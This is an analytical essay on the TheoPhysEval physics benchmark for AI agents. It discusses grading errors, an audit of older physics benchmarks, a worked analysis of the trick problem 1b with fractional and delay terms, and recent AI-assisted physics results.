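Counting such losses would directly measure how often experts and agents make the same mistake, which is otherwise very hard to estimate. On the three to five problems where the expert was wrong, the original grades would show how often one of the five agents had given the expert's wrong answer.

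A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose an expert is wrong with probability $e$, an agent is wrong with probability $a$, and when both are wrong they give the same answer with probability $s$. If experts and agents go wrong independently, the expected number of hidden errors in 50 problems is

$$50\times e\times a\times s .$$

The corrections suggest that $e$ is about 0.1. If we assume that $a$ is also 0.1, which is pessimistic for Astra, the result is $0.5\,s$, or at most half a problem.

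For long decimals, $s$ should be tiny. If the expert drops a factor of two and the agent misreads a boundary condition, their answers will almost never agree to four digits. Wrong answers are more likely to match by chance when the answer is short, such as the whole number in 8b.

Two solvers who make the same mistake can still agree on a long decimal, because the same wrong formula produces the same wrong digits. One model can repeat a mistake in this way when it attempts a problem several times. In the audit of older benchmarks by Sous and others, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find three symmetry factors for a question about Feynman diagrams and add them. In all four attempts, it correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, getting $35/384$ instead of 192. On another question, in three of four attempts, the model took a minus sign from a paper where it was correct for a related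 quantity and used it in a calculation where it was wrong.

A contributor and an agent are less alike than two attempts by one model, but they often work from the same published paper, and an error in it could end up in both answers. Contributors' use of AI tools, in both the original solution and the recheck, adds to the risk of shared errors. A recheck done with Astra's help would have been less independent than one the contributor did alone.

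The other agents' answers provide some protection against a mistake shared by Astra and the expert, because an agent with the right answer would be marked wrong and somebody might ask why. With web access, Opus failed only four problems, and the team has a specific explanation for each, so any hidden error is most likely one that Opus shared. Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM had 68 failures between them on that track. A right answer among those would be easy to overlook, since people would naturally assume the weaker agent was wrong.

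### Could Astra have talked an expert out of a right answer?

For this to happen, the contributor would have to accept a false objection to a calculation they knew well, redo the work with the false step in it, and arrive at Astra's number.

This seems unlikely with some kinds of mistake. If a contributor had missed the factor of two in the black-string problem, for instance, and Astra had pointed it out, the contributor could have checked by drawing the picture. Objections about an approximation, or about what a vague question means, are more dangerous because there may be good arguments on both sides.

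Contributors also had a reason to favour their original answers, since most people would rather not find a mistake in their own work. But once they heard that Astra had been right about other people's problems, a contributor with a few days to spare might have been quicker to concede. On balance, the experts probably gave up no more than one correct answer, if any.

### What a blind recheck would add

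A second expert could settle much of this by solving a problem without seeing the contributor's answer or Astra's. If the second expert's answer matched Astra's on a problem whose official answer had been corrected, persuasion could not explain the match. If Astra's answer had matched the contributor's from the start, the second expert's solution could reveal a mistake in both, unless the second expert had picked up the same mistake from the literature.

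Only about five problems were corrected, so checking them would take less work than checking the rest. Setting aside 1b, about 44 answers never changed. If three of those were wrong, a blind check of ten chosen at random would have a 55% chance of including at least one of the three, and a check of 20 would have an 85% chance. If each problem took a day, checking 20 of these and the five corrected ones would take about 25 days of expert work, spread over many specialities. A smaller effort could start with the problems on which contributors used AI and those with short answers.

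Ordinary review does not catch every fault. Expert review of CritPt took an average of more than 40 hours per challenge, according to Epoch AI, yet the auditors still found faults in 21 of the 56 challenges they examined.

### The audit of six older benchmarks

Ali Ansari, Sous and about 50 others, most of them at Yale, published that audit in September 2026, a few weeks before TheoPhysEval. They wanted to know why models scored so badly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them so useful. Experts sorted each case they examined into one of three categories:

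- **Model error.** The question and the reference answer are sound, and the model is wrong.
- **Grader error.** The model is right, but the grading program doesn't recognise its answer. On a question from the benchmark PHYBench about the tension in a rope, Sol answered $P/(3\sqrt6)$ and the key had $\sqrt6\,P/18$. These are equal, but the program gave Sol zero because it compares how expressions are written.
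- **Benchmark error.** The reference answer is wrong, or the question is unclear. A CritPt challenge asks for the energy of a system of interacting spins without writing out the energy formula. Physicists use two conventions for the spins, one with values half the size of the other, and because the formula multiplies spins in pairs, the two energies differ by a factor of four.

Wrong reference answers aren't always subtle. One question in HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is about four stars. To one observer, every pair of stars is separated by the same angle. To a second observer, moving relative to the first, stars 1 and 2 are 90° apart and star 3 is 135° from both. The task is to find $(1-\cos\theta_{14})/(1-\cos\theta_{34})$ for the second observer, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between stars $i$ and $j$.

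Changing observers multiplies each $1-\cos\theta_{ij}$ by one factor for star $i$ and another for star $j$. The factors cancel in the combination

$$\frac{(1-\cos\theta_{14})(1-\cos\theta_{23})}{(1-\cos\theta_{34})(1-\cos\theta_{12})},$$

which is therefore the same for both observers. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so it is 1. Putting in the second observer's angles gives

$$\frac{1-\cos\theta_{14}}{1-\cos\theta_{34}}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}}=2-\sqrt2\approx0.59,$$

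which was Sol's answer. The reference answer was $-\sqrt2$. That is impossible, because $1-\cos\theta$ is never negative.

Sol's scores rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
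| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

On the first four, experts examined only the 250 questions that Sol had failed in a separate run. They attributed 143 of these failures to errors in the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to Sol. The team then dropped the questions with benchmark errors and ran the models again on the remaining questions.

This is the same one-sided rechecking as in TheoPhysEval, and it had a large effect on HLE-Physics. Before the audit, Sol solved an average of about 95 of the 202 questions. Dropping 86 questions that it had failed leaves 116, and 95 out of 116 is 82%, slightly more than the corrected score. The removals alone could therefore explain the whole rise. They may all have been justified, but nobody checked the questions Sol had passed for equally bad ones.

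CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, is a fairer test. Experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not Sol had solved them. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and dropped the other. The grading method stayed the same, and Sol's score still rose by 26 percentage points.

The audit also shows how reliable a single expert's verdict is. Of the 250 failures, 196 had two reviewers, who disagreed on 56. Most of those disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but in 22 cases (11% of the 196), one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. The contributors to TheoPhysEval probably did better, because they were checking their own specialities, while the audit's reviewers were doctoral students who could see an AI-written preliminary review.

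### Why did Astra score so low on CritPt?

Astra scored 98% on TheoPhysEval but, according to Sous, no higher than Sol's 32% on CritPt. The gap might be due to faults in CritPt's key or grading, a difference in tools, or easier problems in TheoPhysEval.

The audit provides strong evidence for the first. CritPt's official solutions are private, so the auditors solved the challenges themselves and used their own answers as the key. They also replaced CritPt's grading program with a language model. With these changes, Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges before any question was repaired. Repairing 19 questions and dropping two raised the score only to 87.5%.

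The 14 challenges that the auditors skipped can't explain the jump in Sol's score. The auditors credited Sol with solving about 46 of the 56 challenges they checked, while the official score amounts to about 23 of all 70. Even if Sol had failed all 14 skipped challenges, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the official figure.

The auditors' key may have been too generous. One reviewer handled each CritPt challenge, and reviewers could use AI tools, so some of their solutions may contain the same mistakes as Sol's. But shared mistakes would account for the gap only if they occurred on more than 20 of the 56 challenges, which is very hard to believe. Anthropic's own audit of CritPt is further evidence against this explanation. Sous and his co-authors report that Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the questions, after which its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4%. Anthropic has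 an interest in high scores, but it used a different set of corrections and a different judge.

It is less clear whether the fault lies in CritPt's answers or in its grading program. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a grading process with several steps. The program first converts a model's answer into a fixed code format, and then a custom script compares it with the key. Depending on the challenge, the answer may be a set of numbers, a formula or a working Python function. The scripts allow for rounding and equivalent formulas, but a right answer could still be marked wrong because of an error at many points in the process. TheoPhysEval avoids some of these errors by converting formulas into numbers.

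Tools probably matter less. Zhu and colleagues found that a code interpreter and web search raised GPT-5's score from 5.7% to 12.6%, but a gain from such a low base is a poor guide to how much tools help a stronger model. In the audit, Sol worked in Codex with tools, so they may explain part of its rise. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 17.7% to 54.6% even though the auditors gave it no tools.

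There is also little sign that TheoPhysEval's problems are easier than CritPt's. Zhu and colleagues compare the CritPt challenges to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a junior graduate student. That sounds easier than TheoPhysEval's problems, described as a day's work for a world expert, though both descriptions are the makers' impressions.

The corrected CritPt scores are in fact not far from those on TheoPhysEval:

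| Company | CritPt, official | CritPt, corrected | TheoPhysEval, with web access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 88% | 98% (GPT-6-Astra) |
| Anthropic | 29% (Claude Fable 5) | 78% | 92% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 18% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 55% | 68% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Z.ai | 15% (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 40% | 42% (GLM 5.3) |

The models in the last column are not the ones that took CritPt, so the comparison is rough. But the companies rank in the same order, and the differences between the last two columns are small enough that they could come from using newer or larger models. Errors in the official CritPt scores would explain most of the puzzle.

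Running Astra on the corrected CritPt would be a simple test of this, and a score near 90% would leave little to explain. CritPt's makers would have to find out what went wrong in the official grading. They keep the solutions to 70 of their 71 challenges private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't challenge individual answers as Astra challenged the experts'.

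## The one problem GPT-6-Astra missed

Astra's only failure with web access was problem 1b, which no other agent solved on either track. The question consists of a picture of a curve and two sentences. Agents must find an autonomous differential equation whose solution matches the curve over the range shown. The equation can have at most five terms and no derivatives above first order, and its coefficients must be round numbers between −1000 and 1000. In the full prompt, agents were also told to output 0 if no such equation existed.

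A differential equation relates a quantity $f$ to its rate of change, written $f'$. For example, $f'=2f$ means that $f$ grows at twice its current size per unit of time. The rate of change is a derivative of order 1, and the rate at which that rate changes is a derivative of order 2. Terms are the pieces added together, and coefficients are the fixed numbers in front of them. An equation is autonomous if time never appears in it on its own, so its solution is the same whether the process starts today or tomorrow. For example, $f'=2f$ is autonomous, but $f'=2f+t$ is not.

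### Working backwards from a curve

TheoPhysEval consists mostly of forward problems, in which the solver knows the laws and calculates what follows from them. Problem 1b is an inverse problem, in which the solver starts from the outcome and has to find the law that produced it.

The person who sets a problem like this has a big advantage over the solver. The setter can write down any equation, run a program once and plot the result, while the solver has to search through all the equations that might have produced the plot. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to recover them from the product. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this "information asymmetry" and say it does not arise with forward problems.

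An inverse problem can also have several answers. A short stretch of curve may fit many equations, and the picture alone can't show which one its author used.

### The published answer

Chandra and colleagues give this equation, for times after $t=0$:

$$f'(t)={}_0D_t^{1/5}f(t)-5\,{}_0D_t^{1/3}f(t)+500f(t-1)+550 .$$

$f$ is $-1.1$ before $t=0$ and jumps to $1.0073\times10^{-5}$, or about 0.00001, at $t=0$. They report that the solution closely follows the plotted curve from $t=0$ to $t=5$.

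Most courses on differential equations don't cover two kinds of term that appear here. The symbols with a $D$ are derivatives of order one fifth and one third, and $f(t-1)$ is the value of $f$ one unit of time earlier.

### A third of a derivative

Differentiating $t^k$ once gives $k\,t^{k-1}$. Doing this $n$ times lowers the power by $n$ and puts a ratio of factorials in front. With the gamma function in place of the factorials, the same rule works for a fractional order $\alpha$:

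$$D^{\alpha}t^k=\frac{\Gamma(k+1)}{\Gamma(k+1-\alpha)}\,t^{k-\alpha}.$$

For instance, the half-derivative of $t$ is about $1.13\sqrt t$, and the half-derivative of that is 1, the ordinary derivative of $t$.

For functions other than powers, the answer to 1b uses a definition named after Riemann and Liouville. For an order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it starts with a weighted total of the past values of $f$:

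$$I(t)=\int_0^t\frac{f(s)}{(t-s)^{\alpha}}\,ds .$$

The total runs from time zero and gives the most weight to recent values. The fractional derivative is the ordinary derivative of this total, divided by $\Gamma(1-\alpha)$. It therefore depends on every value since time zero, while an ordinary derivative depends only on values near the present moment. Oddly, the fractional derivative of a constant isn't zero. For the constant 1, it is $t^{-\alpha}/\Gamma(1-\alpha)$, which fades slowly with time.

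Such terms do occur in physics. The vortex problem, 1c, includes a "history force" on particles in a fluid, which comes from the flow that a particle has already disturbed. The force amounts to a derivative of order one half.

### Delay terms

In a delay equation, a quantity's current rate of change depends on its value at an earlier time. The number of births in an animal population, for example, depends on how many animals were born long enough ago to have grown up.

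To solve an ordinary first-order equation, one needs a single starting value, that of $f$ at time zero. With a delay of one unit, one needs the value of $f$ throughout the interval from $t=-1$ to $t=0$, because the equation uses those earlier values. In 1b that value is $-1.1$, and the published answer doesn't cover that part of the curve.

### How the equation makes the curve

During the first unit of time, $f(t-1)$ is $-1.1$, so the delay term is $500\times(-1.1)=-550$, which cancels the 550. Only the fractional terms are left, and they shrink $f$ from its tiny starting value.

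Just after $t=1$, the delay term depends on $f$ just after time zero, which is about 0.00001 instead of $-1.1$. The delay term is then about 0.005, too small to cancel the 550, so the slope of the curve jumps from almost zero to about 550.

If nothing held it back, $f$ would reach 550 at $t=2$. The term with $-5$ in front acts as a brake, though, and the other fractional term only partly offsets it, so $f$ gets to about 130. From then on the delay term feeds the earlier growth back in, multiplied by 500, and $f$ takes off. Solving the equation independently gives these approximate values:

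| $t$ | $f(t)$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 130 |
| 3 | 12,000 |
| 4 | 850,000 |
| 5 | 50 million |

The growth gradually settles down to a steady rate. Suppose that at late times $f$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$. A derivative of order $\alpha$ then multiplies it by very nearly $\lambda^\alpha$, and going back one unit multiplies it by $e^{-\lambda}$. The constant 550 no longer matters, so

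$$\lambda=\lambda^{1/5}-5\lambda^{1/3}+500e^{-\lambda}.$$

The solution is $\lambda\approx3.87$, which means that $f$ eventually grows about 48-fold in each unit of time.

### Checking the answer against the prompt

| Condition in the prompt | The published equation | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A differential equation | Has a delay and fractional derivatives | Not in the usual sense |
| Autonomous | Its coefficients are constant, but its fractional derivatives count from $t=0$ | Doubtful |
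| No derivative of order above 1 | Orders 1, 1/3 and 1/5 | Yes |
| At most five terms | Five, counting $f'$ | Yes |
| Round coefficients between −1000 and 1000 | 1, −5, 500 and 550 | Yes |
| Matches the curve | Close match from $t=0$ to $t=5$ | Yes |

Chandra and colleagues concede that their answer plays on the phrase "differential equation". They don't discuss the second condition, which may be the bigger problem.

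Time doesn't appear on its own in the equation as printed. But the small 0 in front of each $D$ means that the fractional derivatives cover only the time since $t=0$, so the equation depends on the starting time. Extending the derivatives to all earlier times, with $f$ at $-1.1$ before $t=0$, would remove this dependence, but it would also change the curve. $f$ would sink back to about $-1$ by $t=1$ and reach only about 23 at $t=2$, instead of 130. The published solution therefore works only with an equation that is not autonomous in the ordinary sense.

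### Could an ordinary equation have fitted?

An ordinary first-order autonomous equation has the form $f'=F(f)$, where $F$ is a fixed rule that gives the slope for each value of $f$. So the graph of $f$ must have the same slope every time it returns to the same height.

The solution in the table breaks this rule. It passes through 0.000005 during the first unit of time, while falling very slowly, and again just after $t=1$, while rising with a slope of about 550. So no equation of the form $f'=F(f)$, however many terms it has, can reproduce the solution exactly. An agent that used the textbook definition of "autonomous differential equation" and required an exact match could have correctly concluded that the answer was 0.

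However, the prompt only requires matching a picture, and an approximate match might have been enough. Exponential growth of around 50-fold per unit would follow the later part of the curve fairly well but would not reproduce the sudden start at $t=1$.

Once delays and fractional derivatives are allowed, the difficulty is the opposite one, because too many equations fit. Chandra and colleagues say that others with similar coefficients also work. It isn't hard to find one:

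$$f'(t)=-4\,{}_0D_t^{1/3}f(t)+500f(t-1)+550 .$$

This drops the derivative of order one fifth and changes the $-5$ to $-4$. The two fractional derivatives have much the same effect over a unit of time, so one can largely replace the other. With the same starting values, the simpler equation gives a result within about 1% of the original at $t=2$ and about 10% too high at $t=5$. The 10% error is small for a quantity that has grown more than a trillion-fold since $t=1$, and slightly different coefficients would reduce it.

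The solver also has to make up the unseen values of $f$ before $t=0$, which gives even more freedom. During the first unit of time, the delay term depends only on those values. A suitable choice could match almost any smooth curve between $t=0$ and $t=1$, so only the curve after $t=1$ really tests the equation.

Problem 1b has no numerical answer because asking for the coefficient of a particular term would have failed solvers whose equations fitted just as well. The team was prepared to judge the fit by eye instead.

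### What the agents did

The ten unsuccessful attempts varied enormously in cost:

| Agent | Cost with web access (USD) | Cost without (USD) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Opus | 16.72 | 15.99 |
| Gemini | 2.27 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| GLM | 2.13 | 4.06 |

With web access, Astra wrote fewer tokens on 1b than on any of the other 49 problems. It wrote about 3,000, roughly as many as it needed for the friction formula in 3a, which every agent solved. Opus, also with web access, wrote more tokens on 1b than on any other problem except 6d, which was about the magnesium and boron crystal.

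Chandra and colleagues don't report what each agent answered. Astra's short attempts suggest that it either decided early that no equation existed or settled for a poor fit. It had also given up quickly on 7g when it had no web access, though that problem did have an answer. Opus clearly tried harder but also failed.

Astra did better in a private chat separate from the graded runs. It guessed that the equation would need both fractional derivatives and delay terms, but it didn't search thoroughly enough to find the right parameters. The paper doesn't say what the person in the chat told Astra, so a hint may have helped it make the guess.

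Guessing the type of equation was probably the hardest step. For times after $t=1$, a solver can calculate every term from the plotted curve, including the delayed value, without knowing what happened before $t=0$. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data, then gives the best coefficients for any choice of delay and fractional orders. Only nine fractions between 0 and 1 have denominators up to 5, which makes 36 pairs. Trying each pair with a handful of delays would take a few hundred fits, which an ordinary computer could do quickly.

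It would still take some care, because values read from a picture are slightly wrong, differentiating them magnifies the errors, and the largest values would dominate a fit that weights all the points equally. The solver would also have to round the coefficients and check that the curve still matched. But these are routine difficulties, and Astra handled much harder numerical work elsewhere in the test. Its failure to finish the search in the chat therefore looks like a real shortcoming that the wording of the prompt doesn't excuse.

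### Was it a fair question?

Kagan-Kans calls 1b "something of a trick question", which seems right. To most physicists, "differential equation" without further explanation means one with ordinary derivatives and no delays. The team makes this distinction in the prompt for 1d, about a charge acted on by the field it produced earlier. There they call the equation a "functional differential equation", contrast it with an ordinary one and supply the complete past that the delay requires. They also state in the prompt for 1c that the history force is included. Even an agent that knew all about delays and fractional derivatives had little reason to think that 1b allowed them.

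The prompt's wording contains a hint, at least in hindsight. It rules out derivatives "of order greater than 1" rather than asking for a first-order equation, which leaves room for orders below 1. The corner in the curve at $t=1$ is another clue, since the solution of a smooth ordinary equation doesn't suddenly change slope without an outside cause, while solutions of delay equations often do.

Chandra and colleagues accept that the problem might seem unfair, strictly speaking, but argue that physicists often have to work out an underlying process from noisy data and sometimes have to relax their initial assumptions. This is true, and none of the other 49 problems tests these skills so directly. A good researcher who found that no ordinary equation fitted would probably ask whether the system had some kind of memory.

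But that researcher would normally have more information. They would know what the curve measured and in what units, and could rule out equations that made no physical sense. They could often repeat the experiment from a different starting point, which would help to reveal a delay. They would also have no guarantee that the law has at most five terms and round coefficients, and no option of answering 0. The solver of 1b has only one unlabelled process and a set of rules that the official answer doesn't strictly follow.

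The generous grading makes up for the many possible answers, but not for the option of answering 0. With that option, agents had to decide whether an equation existed, and any that took the words in their usual sense and said no would fail. One more sentence in the prompt, saying that delays and fractional derivatives were allowed, would have fixed most of this. The problem would still have been hard, but a failure would have been much easier to interpret.

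Problem 1b would need repair by the standard that Sous and his co-authors applied to older benchmarks. If it were excluded, Astra would score 49 out of 49 with web access and 46 out of 49 without web access. The ranking of the agents would not change, because all of them failed 1b.

Chandra and colleagues think they could have lowered the scores by writing more inverse problems like this one. They chose not to because they wanted a representative set. If they had added four more and Astra had failed them all, its score would have dropped from 98% to about 91%.

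## What solving such problems says about doing physics research

Chandra and colleagues don't think that a score of 98% makes Astra a physicist. Their argument has three premises:

1. Research in theoretical physics means building theories, choosing good questions to ask of them, turning those questions into calculations, and doing the calculations.
2. TheoPhysEval tests only the last of these.
3. An agent can be excellent at calculating without being excellent at the rest.

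So a near-perfect score doesn't show that an agent can do research on its own. Agents may have the other abilities research requires, but the test didn't measure them.

The second premise slightly understates what the test requires. In the black-string problem, for instance, the solver has to decide what to calculate before starting. But a physicist had already picked the question and knew it had an answer. Laughlin's work on the fractional quantum Hall effect, the example Sous uses in *Is Physics Dead?*, shows how much of research this leaves out. A TheoPhysEval problem based on that work would probably supply Laughlin's formula and ask for an energy, so the prompt would already contain nearly everything that won the Nobel Prize.

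The third premise is the most debatable. Physics departments select people through olympiads, admissions tests and qualifying exams, as if calculating well and having good judgment go together. That may be reasonable for people, but a language model has read far more papers than any person, so it may calculate well for reasons that have little to do with its judgment.

### Better than the best humans?

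Chandra and colleagues write in their introduction that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers" at concrete calculation, even in specialised topics. In their closing discussion they make the weaker claim that agents match world experts within a speciality and exceed any individual in breadth.

The claim about breadth is safe, but the claim about accuracy is much harder to judge without a human comparison group. The closest thing to one is the contributors' own first answers. Probably three to five of those were wrong where Astra was right, while Astra failed only 1b. This is weak evidence that Astra is more accurate, because if the two were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time, and one at least as uneven as three to one about 63% of the time.

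The comparison is unfair to both Astra and the contributors. It favors the contributors because they picked problems they could already solve, and because nobody looked for mistakes in answers that Astra agreed with. But they also had less reason to check an answer for a test than one they were about to publish under their own names, so their error rate on the test may overstate how often they make mistakes in published work.

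Every problem also needed a known solution, which excluded calculations too hard for any human. Astra could keep up with the experts and catch their mistakes, but it couldn't show how far beyond them it could go. The claim that it matches experts is therefore well supported, while the claim that it surpassed them is plausible but untested.

### Nine loops

A calculation outside the test gives the bolder claim some support. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a hard problem from his old field. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that he wanted one that was computationally hard. Progress in mathematics depends on ideas, and nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it.

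One of the problems was to calculate how six particles scatter in planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Physicists write the answer, called an amplitude, as a series in the strength $g$ of the force:

$$A=A_0+g^2A_1+g^4A_2+\dots$$

The term $A_L$ is the "$L$-loop" correction. The work grows exponentially with the number of loops, and most calculations stop at two or three. For this amplitude, a group around Lance Dixon of Stanford had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. They used the bootstrap method, which starts with a large collection of candidate functions and uses physical laws to eliminate those that can't be part of the answer.

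Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 then calculated the ninth loop. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that Anthropic's team gave Claude a one-sentence description of the problem and then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Over several days, Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each route cost roughly USD 1,000 to 2,000. Dixon verified the result.

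Von Hippel is fairly restrained about what this means. On his blog, 4gravitons, in *It Got to My Field* (2026), he says the problem had a clear recipe that physicists had refined over several papers. He had expected it to need a new technique to get around the computing cost, and it didn't. Another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. (Anthropic paid him for the guest post. He says the opinions were his own, and that he hasn't seen the logs of the run.)

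So the nine-loop result is "turn-the-crank" research on a larger scale. But it shows that an agent can follow a difficult procedure for days without losing track, which TheoPhysEval couldn't show because most of its problems had an eight-hour limit.

This ability seems to be recent. In March, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) described how Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, guided an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, through a calculation in particle physics. He got a paper out of it in two weeks instead of the usual year, but it took 110 drafts and constant supervision. He also reports that the leading models had all failed badly when he gave them the whole task in a single prompt. His task differs from the nine-loop run, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress, but von Hippel also doubts that the run would have worked six months earlier.

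### When the conditions change

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with two tracks. On the Reproduce track, a model must derive a published result from stated premises, without the paper or any tools. On the Discover track, each question changes something in a published study, and the model must work out what follows. Many TheoPhysEval problems came about in much the same way, but PHYRD grades several parts of each derivation and counts a problem as solved only if every part is right.

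| Track | Problems | Tools | Lowest score of five models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | 63 | No | 49% (Kimi K2.6) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Discover | 43 | No | 19% (Qwen3.7-Max) | 74% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Discover | 43 | Yes | 30% (GLM-5.2) | 79% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Astra wasn't among the five models, so these scores can't be compared directly with its 98%, but the kinds of error are more informative. Zhang and colleagues compared 209 pairs of Discover answers, written with and without tools. With tools, calculation errors fell from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors stayed about the same. This somewhat supports the third premise, since it suggests that a model's calculations can improve a lot while its grasp of the concepts hardly changes.

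Of the 31 parts that the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got wrong on the Reproduce track, 20 were incomplete or unsupported. Some of these answers stated a result without the derivation the question required, and TheoPhysEval doesn't grade derivations.

The name "Discover" overstates what the second track tests, though. The question specifies what changes, what stays fixed and what to derive, so the model doesn't have to find anything worth discovering.

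### Problems nobody has solved

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models 82 problems that were still open in the research literature, 36 of them in physics. Each model had up to 12 hours per problem and no web access. These problems have no answer key, so four language models judged the solutions. The judges credited Astra with solving 15, 13, 9 and 9 of the problems, an average of 14%. No other model averaged more than about 7%.

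These percentages are rough, partly because the judges were language models, which can miss a gap in a proof. The most generous judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, also comes from the same company as Astra, although the second most generous, Kimi-K3, does not. But even nine solutions would be a lot for problems that experts had left open.

One of the physics problems concerns an estimate that Linus Pauling made for ice. Each oxygen atom in ice has four neighbours, with one hydrogen atom on each link, and two of the four hydrogens must sit close to it. This is like drawing an arrow on every link so that each site has as many arrows pointing in as out. Pauling estimated the number of ways to do it by treating the sites as independent. With $N$ sites and $d$ links at each, there are $Nd/2$ links, and the estimate is

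$$W\approx 2^{Nd/2}\left[\frac{1}{2^{d}}\binom{d}{d/2}\right]^{N}.$$

For $d=4$ this gives $1.5^N$. The exact result for a large square grid grows as about $1.54^N$, so the estimate is close but slightly low. The open question was whether the error in the entropy disappears as $d$ grows, however large the network is.

Qwen3.8-Max proved the result only for networks whose size is tied to $d$. Kimi-K3 reduced one family of cases to another estimate, which it couldn't prove. Astra found a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the network, which takes more than following a routine method, and all four judges accepted its solution.

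The fall from 98% to 14% gives some idea of how much harder it is to settle an open question than to adapt a known method. The comparison is rough, because more than half of Li and colleagues' problems are in mathematics and they are graded quite differently. People also still do the first stages of research for their benchmark. Each prompt includes the question, why it matters and what others have tried, and the team favoured problems whose solutions are relatively easy to check.

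### A physicist's strategy and Astra's proof

The weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which makes the Standard Model a "chiral" theory. Physicists often define a theory precisely by putting it on a lattice, a grid of points that replaces continuous spacetime. They had tried for decades without success to do this for chiral theories.

The simplest way of putting a particle such as an electron on a grid with spacing $a$ replaces each component $p$ of its momentum with $\sin(ap)/a$. This is zero at $p=0$, as it should be, but also at $p=\pi/a$. In four dimensions, there are $2^4=16$ points where every component is 0 or $\pi/a$, so one particle turns into 16. A later method, called overlap fermions, removes the extra copies and keeps the chirality, but it leaves a phase undetermined, which physicists have to choose consistently for every possible arrangement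 of the force fields.

Martin Lüscher solved this for forces like electromagnetism by shrinking the field $A$ smoothly to zero. If $A$ is multiplied by $t$, the field strength is multiplied by $t$ as well, so a weak field stays weak. For the nuclear forces, the field strength has a second part that is quadratic in $A$:

$$F(tA)=t\,dA+t^2A\wedge A .$$

The two parts may nearly cancel at $t=1$ but not at $t=1/2$, so the field can become too strong for the method halfway down.

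Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, gets around this with finer and finer grids. If $T_n$ is the phase that builds up around a closed loop of field arrangements on the $n$th grid, then

$$T_0=\frac{T_0}{T_1}\cdot\frac{T_1}{T_2}\cdots\frac{T_{n-1}}{T_n}\cdot T_n .$$

Each ratio comes from comparing two neighbouring grids, and the last factor approaches 1 as the grids get finer. The sum of the corrections is finite because of a cancellation among the charges of the Standard Model's particles.

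Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who also has a position at OpenAI, says he proposed extending Lüscher's result by refining the grid. By his account, the strategy went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts before it became what he calls an "Astra-led proof". He also says that he and his colleagues suggested ways to check the proof and that Astra carried them out, including by writing a version for the proof checker Lean.

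The physicist Edward Witten took up the result within weeks in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026). He credits Craig with "several new ideas" and gives a variant that keeps the particles in continuous space instead of on a lattice. It fills in the force field smoothly between the grid points and then uses a known formula for such particles. Stephen Hsu independently published the same variant. Witten also notes that, in part of the construction, Craig re-proves from scratch facts already in the literature.

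Craig had predicted that more elegant solutions existed. The first proof of a hard theorem is often clumsy even when humans write it, so a long proof that rebuilds known results doesn't necessarily show a lack of taste. Neither version is practical yet. Witten explains that his version can't use Monte Carlo sampling, the standard way to simulate such theories, because the quantities that would serve as probabilities aren't all positive.

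### Has an agent made a breakthrough in physics?

Chandra and colleagues state that autonomous agents have not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They cite Craig's paper as a case of an expert using an agent. That description seems right, since Craig chose the problem and proposed the strategy.

A harder case for their statement came around the end of October, about three weeks after they submitted their paper, when OpenAI announced an AI-produced proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Theories of this type describe every known force except gravity. Physicists have used them for decades with approximations and simulations, but nobody had proved that the exact theory makes mathematical sense. Such a proof is the first part of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems.

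OpenAI sent the proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theory, and he formed a committee of five to check it. On 25 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was really Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also criticised the submission for not properly crediting the earlier work it relies on.

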